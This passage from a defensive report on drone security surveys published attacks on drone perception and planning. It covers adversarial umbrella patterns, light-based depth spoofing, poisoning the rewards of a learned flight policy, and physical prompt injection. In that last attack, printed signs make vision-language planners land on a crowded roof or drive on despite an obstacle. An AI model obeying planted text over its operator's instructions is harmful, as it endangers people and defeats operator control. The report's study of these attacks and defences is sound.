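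Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, which suggests that the pattern mattered. Its pattern was simpler and looked roughly like a standing person. The progressive patterns worked best on the models they were designed for but transferred poorly to others, averaging 4.0 percent in video tests, compared with 13.1 percent for the simpler ones. The 100 percent result and the commercial results therefore come from different umbrellas, and no trial has shown a progressive pattern pulling in a commercial drone.

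Xie and colleagues also surveyed 200 people in the United States about whether the attack would attract attention. Of these, 78.6 percent saw nothing abnormal about using an umbrella on a dry day. About 13 percent found the FlyTrap design eye-catching, but only 5.9 percent considered it suspicious. This suggests that passers-by would not intervene. A supervisor watching the drone's video would have a better chance of noticing, because the attacker has to point the umbrella straight at the camera.

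The team reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publishing. UC Irvine (2026), the team's university, points out that people being stalked could also use the attack to stop a drone that is harassing them.

### False depth and false obstacles

Many drones use two cameras to measure distance. An object appears in slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the software calculates:

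distance = focal length × space between cameras / shift in position

With a focal length of 800 pixels and cameras 5 centimetres apart, a shift of 4 pixels between the left and right pictures means a distance of 10 metres, and a shift of 20 pixels means 2 metres. To measure the shift, the software first has to decide which point in the left picture matches which point in the right. An attacker who causes a wrong match can create a false obstacle or make a real one seem farther away. Small errors matter most at long range, where measuring a 4-pixel shift as 3 pixels would turn 10 metres into more than 13.

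In the best-known attack of this kind, *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2022) shone light at a commercial drone's cameras to create false depth readings, up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. The drone stopped suddenly or drifted a long way, and combining several sensors did not prevent this. According to Michigan State University (2022), lens hoods and better obstacle-avoidance software could block the attack, so drones sold since then may be less vulnerable.

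In *Rolling in the Deep*, Guo and Tan exploit the way many cameras record a picture row by row. Light that changes during the recording can leave faint stripes. If the stripes differ between two pictures the software is comparing, it may match the wrong points, even though a person would see nothing unusual.

Drones with only one camera can use a learned model to estimate depth from a single picture. In *GPS Denied IBVS-Based Navigation and Collision Avoidance of UAV* (2025), a drone using such a model while following a marker avoided obstacles and returned to its target, but without the model it lost sight of the marker or hit the obstacle.

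*Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that made parts of real objects disappear from a model's single-image depth estimate by projecting light onto them. The attack tested each candidate pattern on the real object and used the results to choose the next one, so it did not need an exact simulation of the projector and camera. It was not tested on a drone, and projecting a bright enough pattern outdoors in daylight would be difficult.

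Attackers may instead spoof satellite navigation signals, which Jung and colleagues consider easier than falsifying depth images. Spoofing can defeat obstacle avoidance in the systems they studied because those systems feed both position and depth into one neural network.

### Recognising a landing site

Delivery drones often land on a marker or lower a parcel onto one. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025) describes the move from simple letters such as "H" to square codes that encode an identity number. Fog, glare, shadows and low resolution make these codes harder to read. Learned detectors cope better with poor light and partly hidden markers, but they are vulnerable to adversarial patterns.

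An attacker may be able to use a copy of a standard marker instead of an adversarial pattern, because anyone can photograph a marker and print it. A full-size copy in the next garden could draw the drone to the wrong place. A smaller copy could make the drone overestimate its height if it relies on the marker's apparent size. If the software expects a marker 1 metre wide and the copy is half as wide, a drone 5 metres up will calculate a height of 10 metres and may descend too fast. A downward rangefinder would expose the height error, and a check against the customer's coordinates would catch a copy that is far enough from them.

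In an emergency, a drone may have to choose an unmarked place to land. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that gives every pixel a risk value and guides the drone to a low-risk area. The software keeps the chosen point stable over time, so a brief error should not send the drone somewhere else. This helps with passing cars and changing light, but it might not protect against a pattern painted on a roof, which would appear in every frame.

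A tampered model is another risk for both kinds of landing. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) examines backdoors in landing systems.

### When a perception error becomes a collision

A vision model can make a serious error without causing an accident. In their 2025 review of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues traced how errors pass from a sensor through tracking and planning to the vehicle's movement. Their analysis suggests four main conditions for a collision or an emergency stop.

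| Condition | The error can cause harm if | The error is likely to fade if |
|---|---|---|
| Other sensors | The deceived sensor has the most influence | Another sensor contradicts it and the software listens |
| Duration | It lasts for many frames | It appears briefly and the tracker smooths it out |
| Distance | It concerns something close to the vehicle's path | It concerns something far away |
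| Situation | The vehicle's next manoeuvre depends on it | The vehicle would do the same thing anyway |

Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the review, researchers tested only four against a system that combined different sensors. A high success rate against a camera model alone is therefore weak evidence that an attack would bring down a drone with radar or lidar.

A simple calculation shows why duration matters. Suppose a drone flying at 15 metres a second can brake at 3 metres per second squared, so it needs 37.5 metres to stop. If its camera can first recognise a mast at 60 metres, the drone has 22.5 metres, or 1.5 seconds, in which to notice it in time. At 30 frames a second, that is 45 frames. If an adversarial pattern hides the mast in 95 percent of frames and each frame is independent, the chance of hiding it in all 45 is:

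0.95⁴⁵ = 0.10, or about 10 percent

Software that brakes after a single detection would also stop for many false alarms. If the drone instead waits for three detections before braking, the attacker's chance of success rises to about 61 percent. Consecutive frames look alike, so real errors tend to persist across several frames, which also helps the attacker.

Later stages of the software can make a small error worse. In an experiment with recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history, and the software temporarily stopped predicting where the car would go. In another experiment, delaying the lidar data by one second made the system miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

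Real systems also contain safeguards that laboratory versions leave out. For example, the driving software Baidu Apollo does not predict the movement of nearly stationary objects, which would block one published attack that relies on a false prediction of a parked car's movement.

FlyTrap meets all four conditions unusually well. The drone uses its camera to control its distance from the attacker, the tracker carries the error from frame to frame, the attacker is close by, and the drone's only task is to follow that person. Few attacks on a passing delivery drone would have all these advantages.

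### Defences against an attacker who knows about them

One defence is adversarial training, in which developers add attack patterns to the training images and teach the model to respond correctly despite them. An attacker can then design a new pattern against the retrained model. Xie and colleagues knew of no such training designed for trackers that follow a single object. Sharifi and colleagues add that adversarial training is resource-intensive for small drones, and that researchers have tested most visual defences only on fixed sets of images.

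Blurring or otherwise altering the picture before analysis also gives little protection, because pattern designers already allow for such changes. Xie and colleagues discuss a method that cleans each frame for a tracker, but consider it too slow for a drone. A tracker that processes fewer frames a second is more likely to lose its target.

Consistency checks look for behaviour that does not make sense over time or between models. Xie and colleagues tested two such checks on recorded video, first with ordinary FlyTrap patterns and then with patterns adapted to avoid each check.

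| Defence | What it checks | Alarms in normal tracking | Alarms for ordinary FlyTrap | Alarms for adapted FlyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Whether the box changes as a pedestrian's would | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | Whether an object detector and a body-pose model support the tracker | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

The adapted pattern gives the box the proportions of a person to evade PercepGuard. To evade VOGUES, it must also fool the object detector and the pose model. These requirements lowered the attack's score by at most about 10 percentage points, and raised it for one tracker.

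The VOGUES result is less clear than the PercepGuard one. The alarm rate of 52.4 percent is far above the 3.7 percent in normal tracking, but a plain umbrella set off the alarm 66.3 percent of the time, so the check cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary umbrella. It would still be useful to an operator who can accept that umbrellas will often interrupt tracking.

A third check, VisionGuard, looks for unusual movements by the drone itself. It missed the attack at every setting the team tried, even settings that raised false alarms in normal tracking. The test used only one simulated attack flight, but the result makes sense because a drone approaching a patterned umbrella moves much as it would if the person were walking away, so VisionGuard cannot detect the deception from motion alone.

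A second type of sensor can resolve that ambiguity. In the earlier example with s = 0.5, the drone estimates from the person's apparent height that they are 20 metres away, when the actual distance is 10 metres. A laser or radar rangefinder pointed at the umbrella would measure 10 metres, because no printed pattern changes how long the pulse takes to return.

How the software combines the two readings matters as much as having them. If it takes the average, the drone stops when:

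(d / 0.5 + d) / 2 = 10, which gives d = 6.7 metres

The attack still pulls the drone more than 3 metres too close. If the software uses the shorter of the two distances, the drone stays at 10 metres. But this rule makes it easier for an attacker to force the drone to back away or stop by creating a false close reading. An operator has to decide which failure is worse, and beside a crowd, an unnecessary stop is usually safer than an approach.

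Attackers can also target the camera and lidar together. Zhang and colleagues describe physical objects that evade detection by both at the same time, and lidar attacks that exploit the way software combines data from the two sensors. As a defence, Ghazanfari and colleagues list checking whether camera and lidar data agree on an object's geometry. This makes attacks harder and more expensive, especially for someone who does not know the drone's exact equipment.

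### What applies to delivery and inspection drones

A delivery drone does not normally follow people, so FlyTrap itself would not work on it. Distance also protects it for most of the flight. The umbrella patterns worked well within 20 metres and might work at 30 or 40, but an Amazon drone in Arizona was cruising at about 60 metres when it had an accident in 2025.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tests printed vehicle decals meant to fool object detectors viewing them from far above. The study assumed that each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so a decal 2 metres wide would be only about 36 pixels across and lose its fine detail. In simulation, the decals beat a control of the same size by no more than 2.6 percentage points on any of four object detectors, which means that much of their apparent success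 came from having something stuck on the vehicle, whatever its pattern.

The decals did better against some models that label every pixel, with a simulated success rate of 12.1 percent in the case that was also tested physically. The physical test detected no effect from printed decals, but its upper limit on the success rate was 13.3 percent, so it could not rule out the simulated figure. Restricting the pattern to printable colours did not reliably protect the models, and it made the pattern stronger against three of six pixel-labelling models. Shrestha and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier work, in which one team reported that printed patterns fooled an overhead detector while others found a large gap between digital and physical results.

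The Arizona accident suggests that an ordinary object can be more dangerous than an adversarial one. According to the investigation text on NTSB Reports (2025), Amazon's ground crew scanned the area for obstructions at 6:58 a.m. and found none. Workers raised a crane between 7:30 and 8:00. At 9:49, in calm weather and good visibility, a delivery drone flew into the boom. A second drone hit the same crane while its operator was assessing the first impact.

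AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon said there was no issue with the drones or their supporting technology. If so, the system relied on the ground crew's scan, and onboard obstacle avoidance was not a dependable backup for a stationary boom. The second collision is also a small example of a common-mode failure, since both drones lacked the same information and news of the first crash did not stop the second drone in time.

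A delivery drone is more exposed to attacks on its camera when it descends. It flies slowly, looks for a marker or a clear patch of ground, and comes within range of printed patterns and projected light. Someone that close could also throw a net over the drone or take the parcel. But a printed pattern works unattended, and one beside a busy docking station could affect every drone that lands there.

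Inspection drones are more like tracking drones, because they spend minutes close to a tower, bridge or turbine and often have to keep a fixed distance from it. If the software judges that distance by the apparent size of a known part, the FlyTrap formula applies directly. If the software measured an insulator at half its true size, for example, a drone meant to stay 10 metres away would move to 5. A drone that measures the distance with lidar avoids this problem but may be vulnerable to the mirror and laser attacks on mapping.

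Inspection also creates a risk that doesn't affect the drone's flight. A pattern that hides a crack or a missing bolt from the vision model could make the inspection report wrong. No flight alarm would reveal the error, so the operator would need people to review a sample of the images or compare them with earlier inspection results.

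## Planning and decisions by learned and language models

After a drone's software estimates the drone's position and identifies what is nearby, it has to choose an action, such as continuing, waiting or landing somewhere else. Most drones choose by following rules that programmers wrote. Researchers are also testing neural networks that learn to fly by trial and error, and language models that write a plan for the flight controller. An attacker could exploit a language model by placing words in front of the drone's camera, because the model may treat them as instructions.

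### Three ways to choose an action

Suppose the medicine drone reaches the customer's garden and finds people standing where it should lower the parcel. Under fixed rules, the drone might hover for 30 seconds, check again, and fly home if the people are still there. An engineer can read these rules and predict what the drone will do. An attacker who makes the garden look occupied can stop the delivery but cannot make the drone do anything outside the rules.

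A learned policy is a neural network that takes in the drone's observations, such as its speed and depth images, and produces an action, such as a direction to fly. During training, usually in a simulator, the drone tries many actions, earning points for progress and losing them for collisions. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected total:

total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ is the reward after the second, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The policy may learn to handle gusts and narrow gaps that no programmer planned for but, as with a vision model, nobody can check it by reading it.

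In the third method, a vision-language model receives a camera image, a summary of the drone's condition and the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt). It outputs a plan, such as flying to the left-hand roof and descending, and a conventional controller carries it out. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites prototypes of this kind for disaster response and emergency landing, where a drone may meet situations its programmers did not foresee.

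Of fixed rules, learned flight policies and language-model planners, only fixed rules are clearly in commercial use for deciding what a drone does. PX4 and ArduPilot use them for missions, geofences and failsafes. Commercial drones also carry learned vision models that recognise obstacles such as cranes, but deciding how to avoid an obstacle is a separate task. Learned flight policies and language-model planners still appear mainly in research prototypes and simulations. Delivery companies publish little about their planning software, so some may already use a learned policy for part of it. Burbano and colleagues say that commercial controllers can work with general-purpose language models, but the study they cite connected ChatGPT to PX4 in a simulator.

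Slow responses are one obstacle to using language models. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 45 metres while a model spends three seconds on an answer, so the model can choose a landing site but cannot keep the aircraft level. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in the scene that makes a robot's model reason longer than necessary. Such text could make even a correct decision arrive too late.

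### Misleading a learned flight policy

An attacker can change a policy's observations during flight or interfere with its training beforehand. Changing observations requires no access to the software. Suppose a policy chooses the action with the highest score, and scores flying straight on at 4.8 and climbing at 5.0. A false reading can look plausible and still raise the first score by 0.3, making the drone fly straight on instead of climbing. The attacker has to do this only when the choice matters, such as when the drone is approaching a crane. The simulated spoofing attack by Jung and colleagues worked this way, giving a learned navigation system a false position.

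Interfering with training can require surprisingly few changes. Suppose a policy has to choose between flying through a gap beside a crane and taking a longer route. In the gap, the drone gets through 95 percent of the time and earns 10 points, but it loses 100 if it collides. The longer route always earns 6.

average for the gap = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

The policy learns to go round. Now suppose that someone relabels half of the collisions as successes:

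average for the gap = 0.975 × 10 − 0.025 × 100 = 7.25

The attacker changed only one in forty of the records about the gap, but the policy now favors it. A backdoor, which vision models can also contain, would be harder to find.

Most published attacks on learned policies involve robot arms. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reviews attacks on models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. In the studies it cites, adversarial patterns reduced task success to zero, altered surface textures caused failure rates of up to 96.7 percent, and another method left robots persistently unresponsive. In two more studies, researchers hid backdoors in add-on components that developers download and attach to a larger model. These percentages do not apply to drones, which move faster and detect objects from farther away. The add-on components are a more direct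 concern because a drone developer might well use them.

An operator can reduce both risks by putting fixed limits on the policy's output. If software limits the drone to 2 metres a second within 10 metres of an obstacle, a corrupted policy cannot make it fly faster there unless the attacker also hides the obstacle from that software.

### Why a sign can act as an instruction

A vision-language model converts both the camera image and the operator's text into lists of numbers of the same kind, then generates its answer from all of them together:

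answer = language model(encoded image, encoded instructions)

A language model that plans from camera images and an operator's request cannot reliably tell the operator's words from words on a poster. The model has learned to read text in images and to follow instructions, and physical prompt injection exploits both abilities. The attacker places text in the scene, the camera captures it, and the model's plan follows that text instead of the operator's request.

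An adversarial pattern, by contrast, depends on a precise arrangement of colours that means nothing to a person. Burbano and colleagues tried one against a model that selects landing sites. When the pattern covered 5.5 percent of the image, it raised the rate of wrong choices from 0 to 10 percent. When it covered 64 percent, the rate reached only 40 percent. Written signs were far more effective against the other models they tested.

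### CHAI: signs that redirect a landing drone

CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", is a method for finding signs that can hijack the AI model controlling a drone. The attacker knows the drone's task and the model's system prompt, and can test images on the model in advance, but cannot see its internals. Burbano and colleagues argue that product documents or leaks often reveal system prompts. An operator could try to keep the prompt secret, but other attacks work without it.

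A language model first proposes short phrases. The attacker adds each one to pictures of the scene and uses the target model's answers to guide the next proposal. The attacker then searches for the phrase and colours that work best across many pictures, because the attacker cannot know exactly where the drone will take its photograph.

In the main drone test, each model had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. The attack placed a sign on the crowded roof in simulated aerial images. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the crowded roof 72.75 percent of the time with the sign and never without it. InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model, chose it 66.43 percent of the time with the sign. But it also made the wrong choice in 15.5 percent of cases without a sign, so the attack accounts for only part of the 66.43 percent.

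The signs also worked on images not used in the search, with success rates of 71.38 percent for GPT-4o and 52.22 percent for InternVL. The team then connected the model to a flight simulator, where the drone chose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. A sign describing the debris-covered roof as safe diverted it in 92 percent of runs. The model's explanation was that the clear roof looked empty but nothing marked it as safe.

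A second test used CloudTrack, a research system that follows a vehicle matching a written description. An object detector finds the cars in view, and a vision-language model selects the one that fits. Text on an ordinary car made the model identify it as the target police car. The paper's introduction says the attack succeeded up to 95.5 percent of the time, but its results list 92.0 percent for GPT-4o and 92.5 percent for InternVL. On new pictures, the success rate against InternVL fell to 66.5 percent.

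The physical test used a small ground robot with another vehicle blocking its way. Without a sign, 4.28 percent of GPT-4o's responses were to proceed. This rose to 87.76 percent with a printed sign on the other vehicle and 92.50 percent with the sign beside the route. InternVL's rates were 17.40 percent without a sign, 54.29 percent with it on the vehicle and 42.14 percent with it beside the route. These figures count responses to photographs from the robot's camera, not crashes. One GPT-4o response included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision but still recommended it because of the sign.

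Wording mattered more than appearance, but both contributed. In the landing test with GPT-4o, a well-chosen phrase in plain colours succeeded 25.5 percent of the time, and better colours raised this to 72.75 percent. Good colours with a poor phrase succeeded only 6.3 percent of the time. A casual attacker with a marker pen would therefore probably have a much lower success rate than the headline figures.

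### An attack that does not need the system prompt

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a less informed attacker, who knows only the name of the model or system and cannot see the user's request or send test questions to the deployed system. The attacker prepares many candidate texts, uses a separate model to find those easiest to read in a picture, and places the best one where a vision model is likely to attend to it.

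Knowing the planner's name can help an attacker. In a small trial, the team told four models that they were called Nova and showed them images containing an instruction. All four obeyed the instruction when it was addressed to Nova and ignored it when it was addressed to Bob. An operator therefore gains a little protection by not painting the planner's name on the aircraft, although this would not stop attacks that don't use the name.

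The main experiments covered ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all old by late-2026 standards. Attack success rates in simulated streets and buildings reached 98 percent, but never exceeded 35 percent against Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a real ground vehicle, the rates against six models ranged from 80 to 98 percent. The scoring was generous because an attack counted as successful if the attacker's chosen word appeared anywhere in the response. Even a response that reported the sign and refused to obey it could have counted as a successful attack.

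The attack weakened quickly with distance. Its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 93 percent with the sign 1 metre from the vehicle to 36 percent at 5 metres. Against Llama 3.2 90B, it fell from 81 percent to 5 percent. The paper describes the attack as highly robust to changes in viewing angle, but its own measurements contradict this at steep angles. The success rate against GPT-4o fell from 90 percent at 20 degrees from straight on to 12 percent at 60 degrees.

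The apparent size of the sign explains much of this. In the simulated city, GPT-4o followed the text 84 percent of the time when the object carrying it filled 5 percent of the image, and 8 percent of the time when it filled 3 percent. Apparent area falls with the square of distance, so an object that fills 5 percent of the image fills only 3 percent when the camera is 29 percent farther away.

The same measurement gives a rough minimum size for a sign seen by a drone looking straight down. If the camera has a 60-degree horizontal field of view and takes 4:3 pictures, each picture from 60 metres up covers about 3,600 square metres of ground. Five percent of that is 180 square metres, the size of a large roof. From 5 metres up, the picture covers 25 square metres, so a sign of 1.25 square metres is enough. A sharper camera or a model that examines parts of the picture separately could read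 smaller text. Even so, a delivery drone is much more exposed to such signs while descending than while cruising, unless it is choosing between whole rooftops.

### Whether newer models resist

None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, but three other studies from that year included models newer than GPT-4o.

*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on printed instructions photographed through smart glasses. At 1 metre, the success rate was 66.7 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B, 40.5 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 11.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they read the text better. Newer models did not improve consistently. When a sign near some stairs said that the way ahead was flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated this 88.4 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never did. But signs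 giving false directions to an exit led to wrong answers 53.8 percent of the time from Gemini 3 Flash and 23.0 percent of the time from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A robot-arm experiment produced much lower attack success rates. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort fruit and vegetables from photographs of a table with a printed note on it. Over 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0 percent of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent against Qwen3-VL-32B.

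The two earlier studies also included GPT-4o and reported far higher rates, so the model alone does not explain the gap. The notes on the table came from a fixed list of 20 and were not optimised for the target. The scoring was also stricter, since the model had to choose both the item and the basket that the attacker wanted.

| Study | What the models saw | What counted as success | Success rate |
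|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | Simulated roofs, GPT-4o | Choosing the crowded roof | 72.75% |
| Ling and colleagues | A real vehicle's surroundings, six models | The attacker's word in the response | 80–98% |
| Li and colleagues | Photographs from smart glasses at 1 metre, 12 models | An answer that met the attacker's goal | 7–67% |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Photographs of a table, three models | The exact action the attacker wanted | 5–29% |

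Samarakoon and colleagues found that compromised answers almost always mentioned the note, but that many answers mentioned it and still followed the operator's command. The models' written explanations therefore help to show whether a model is safe because it overlooks the text or because it reads the text and rejects it. Safety that depends on overlooking the text may disappear with a better model or a sharper camera.

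Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on both useful and misleading signs. The models often read a sign correctly but did not use it in their plans. Models with stronger spatial perception gave misleading instructions more weight than genuine safety warnings. This suggests that better spatial perception alone does not ensure that a model follows the right signs.

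### What α³-SecBench measures

Attackers can also mislead a language-model planner without placing text in the scene. *α³-SecBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) presents a benchmark of 175 kinds of threat in seven layers: sensors, perception, planning, control, network, edge and cloud computing, and the language model itself. The published benchmark includes more than 20,000 attack scenarios based on a collection of 113,475 simulated missions.

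These missions use text descriptions instead of a real or simulated aircraft. At each turn, the model receives a structured description of the drone's sensor readings, network connection and recent actions. During an attack, the benchmark changes or adds to that description. A sensor attack, for example, might appear as motion sensor readings that contradict each other. The model then selects tools, such as hovering or returning home, and reports whether it suspects an attack.

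The score has three parts. Security measures how quickly the model raises an alarm and how accurately it names the underlying weakness. Resilience measures whether it takes a safe action soon enough, and trust falls when the model calls tools that do not exist or takes dangerous actions:

score = 0.35 × security + 0.35 × resilience + 0.30 × trust

The paper reports testing 23 models on the same 100 attacked missions, although its main table lists 22. The table's scores range from 0.174 to 0.576, while the abstract gives a range of 12.9 to 57.1 percent.

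| Model | Raised an alarm | Took a safe action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.0% | 86.7% | 0.576 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 99.0% | 40.6% | 0.558 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 100% | 33.3% | 0.543 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.9% | 69.7% | 0.501 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 28.0% | 68.0% | 0.486 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 17.5% | 0.362 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 13.4% | 6.2% | 0.174 |

The most useful result is the gap between noticing an attack and responding to it. Claude Opus 4.5 raised an alarm in every mission that the team could score but took a safe action in fewer than one in five. In one mission, Kimi K2 Thinking detected an attack at turn 4, revised its diagnosis several times, kept navigating, and withdrew the alarm at turn 9 although the sensor readings were still inconsistent. Fleet operators should not assume that a planner will act on a problem it describes.

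The high alarm rates are less impressive than they look. During an attack, the description includes a list of symptoms and a hint about which layer is affected, which a real drone would not receive. All 100 missions contain an attack, so the benchmark cannot show how often a model would raise a false alarm on a normal flight. By the published formula, a program that raised an alarm and hovered at the start of every mission, without ever naming the right weakness, could score:

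0.35 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.65

This is higher than any model's score if hovering is a permitted tool, but a drone running such a program would never deliver anything.

Some of the published figures also conflict. The procedure counts a safe action only after an alarm, but Gemini 3 Flash Preview has more safe actions than alarms. GPT-5 Mini scores 0.261 in one table and 0.411 in another that uses the same weights. These conflicts make the exact ranking unreliable. Text-based missions can show whether a model makes sensible decisions when it receives written evidence of trouble, but not whether it would notice the trouble in raw sensor data or whether the drone would have time to carry out the response.

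### A genuine "do not land here" sign

The simplest defence against text in the scene is to make the model ignore it. An operator can tell the model to disregard signs, or use text-recognition software to cover all writing before the image reaches the model. Ling and colleagues found that covering all text gave the strongest protection of the methods they compared. Samarakoon and colleagues found that both approaches greatly reduced successful attacks, but warned that these defences may impair tasks that require reading labels.

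Suppose a gas company has dug up part of the customer's garden because of a leak and put up a sign saying "do not land here". The ground looks flat and empty to the camera, and no map or traffic service records the leak, so a drone that ignores text would lower its parcel beside it. The drone would go elsewhere if it obeyed all text, but then anyone could control it by printing a sign.

The same camera image can contain both legitimate safety warnings and untrusted instructions, with nothing in it to show which is which. Chang and colleagues call this problem trust boundary confusion. They found that six existing defences caused models to miss many useful signs.

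Selective filters are meant to avoid this drawback. Li and colleagues' filter uses a language model to rate how likely each piece of text is to be a malicious instruction, then blurs the suspicious ones. It cut the success rate of attacks that used false safety information against Qwen3-VL-235B from 100 percent to 15.3 percent. But a false "do not land here" sign can have the same wording as a real one, so a filter that checks only the wording cannot tell them apart. Filters that look for particular words are weaker still. Ling and colleagues found that they missed attacks without obviously malicious terms, and the CHAI signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English.

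Chang and colleagues propose separating the component that describes the scene from the one that makes decisions, and checking whether each sign is reliable before it passes between them. In their tests, this preserved more than 95 percent of useful signs and reduced the success rate of misleading ones to about 3 percent. The test cases include emergency landings, so the result is relevant to drones. An attacker who knew how the check worked might succeed more often.

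*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes instructions that an attacker alters before they reach the robot, for example in a task queue, from text that the attacker places in the robot's surroundings. A digital signature can protect the task queue, but it can't verify a gas company's sign in a garden, because the sign has no signature and the repair crew has no account with the drone operator. Burbano and colleagues make the same point about public streets and disaster zones, where the people with important information may be strangers.

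### Limiting what the model can do

An operator can also limit the consequences when a sign misleads the model. One way is to give the model a short list of permitted requests, such as hovering, choosing from approved landing sites, returning home or asking a supervisor. The model should have no way to change a geofence, turn off a failsafe or restart the flight controller. Ordinary software has to enforce the list, because models do not reliably keep to one. In α³-SecBench, GPT-5 Mini called nonexistent tools 686 times in 97 missions.

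A short list is not enough by itself. Both roofs in the CHAI landing test were permitted answers, and the model chose the wrong one. The software therefore also has to check each plan against the mission and the drone's physical surroundings. For a landing, it could require three conditions:

land = approved site AND sensors find it clear AND no warning sign

Signs appear only in the third condition, so a sign can only change the decision from yes to no. The gas company's warning can still prevent approval, but a sign claiming that a crowded roof is safe has no effect.

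| Treatment of signs | Genuine "do not land here" | False "do not land here" | False "safe to land" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them all | Drone may land on a hidden hazard | Delivery goes ahead | No effect |
| Obey them all | Drone goes elsewhere | Delivery fails or moves | Drone may land somewhere dangerous |
| Let them only add caution | Drone goes elsewhere | Delivery fails or moves | No effect |

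The second condition needs a sensor or detector that does not rely on the planner's judgement. Suppose a sign misleads the planner 72.75 percent of the time, as in the CHAI landing test, and a separate people detector misses the crowd 5 percent of the time. If the two errors are independent, the drone lands among people in about 3.6 percent of attacks (0.7275 × 0.05). An attacker could raise that figure by adding an adversarial pattern aimed at the detector, so a laser rangefinder that measures whether the roof is flat and empty would also help. The same reasoning supports independent monitors that can override the planner during flight.

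A language model's check of its own plan is less independent. Samarakoon and colleagues sent the image, the original command and the proposed plan back to the same model in a separate request. This substantially reduced successful attacks, but the second request contained the same misleading note. They also asked the model whether the plan followed the operator's command, a test that a drone diverting because of the gas leak would fail. For a landing drone, it would be better to ask whether the plan stays within the mission's limits and leaves enough battery to reach a safe place.

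If signs can only make a drone more cautious, an attacker can still use them to stop deliveries. This may be easy, because notes that forbade the correct choice were among the few that worked on all three models in the robot-arm study. The attacker could also put warnings on every safe roof and leave a dangerous one unmarked. A working sensor check would reject the dangerous roof, but a drone with a failing battery might then have nowhere to land. In an emergency, the software should therefore drop the third condition before the second and land on a roof that the drone's sensors find clear, even if a sign forbids it.

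On an ordinary delivery, the drone has time to hover and send a picture to a supervisor, who can call the customer. If the supervisor confirms the warning, the fleet platform can close that landing site to every drone, so a mistaken confirmation would affect the whole fleet.

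## Fleet platforms, docking stations and traffic management

All the drones in a fleet take instructions from the same platform, so a supervisor's order to close a landing site reaches every one of them. An intruder in that platform could also reach every drone, without needing a transmitter near the route or a flaw in the aircraft's own software. Docking stations and traffic management services carry a similar risk because many drones act on their data automatically.

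### What the fleet platform controls

For the hypothetical fleet of 200 medicine-delivery drones, the platform does five main jobs.

| Job | Normal use | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Gives supervisors, engineers and customers different powers | Create an account or add powers to a stolen one |
| Route upload | Sends missions, landing sites and closed areas to the drones | Redirect flights or close every landing site |
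| Software distribution | Delivers firmware, settings, maps and vision models | Hold back repairs or send out harmful settings |
| Video and log storage | Keeps images and flight records | Copy the records or delete evidence |
| Remote docking | Opens stations, charges drones and starts flights | Keep drones shut in or launch them at the wrong time |

Message signing on the command link does not stop an intruder who has broken into the fleet platform if the platform holds the signing keys. The platform signs the intruder's commands like any others, and the drones accept them as genuine.

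### The intrusion reported in August 2026

On 27 August 2026, China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, described an intrusion into a platform of this kind in a WeChat notice, *注意！境外间谍情报机关盯上了巡检无人机* (国家安全部, 2026). A large Chinese company was using the platform to operate inspection drones through mobile networks when unusual cross-border traffic appeared. Intruders using several foreign IP addresses had exploited a flaw to bypass authentication, logged in to the platform's administrative side, and viewed inspection records, flight logs and equipment lists. The ministry blames foreign intelligence agencies and says it helped the company block the attack.

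The ministry is the only source for this case. Global Times' *China's MSS warns of foreign spy attacks targeting networked drones* (2026) and a reprint on the legal news site 法治网 cite no other source. The notice does not name the company, the platform or the country behind the attack, and it gives no technical evidence. The intrusion is plausible because login flaws are common in web software. The attribution is harder to assess because attackers can route their traffic through other people's computers and the ministry has an interest in publicising foreign espionage.

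The notice lists four weaknesses in the platforms that intruders had entered.

| Weakness | What the ministry says attackers can do |
|---|---|
| Unrepaired flaws and weak passwords | Gain the power to send flight commands and read equipment status |
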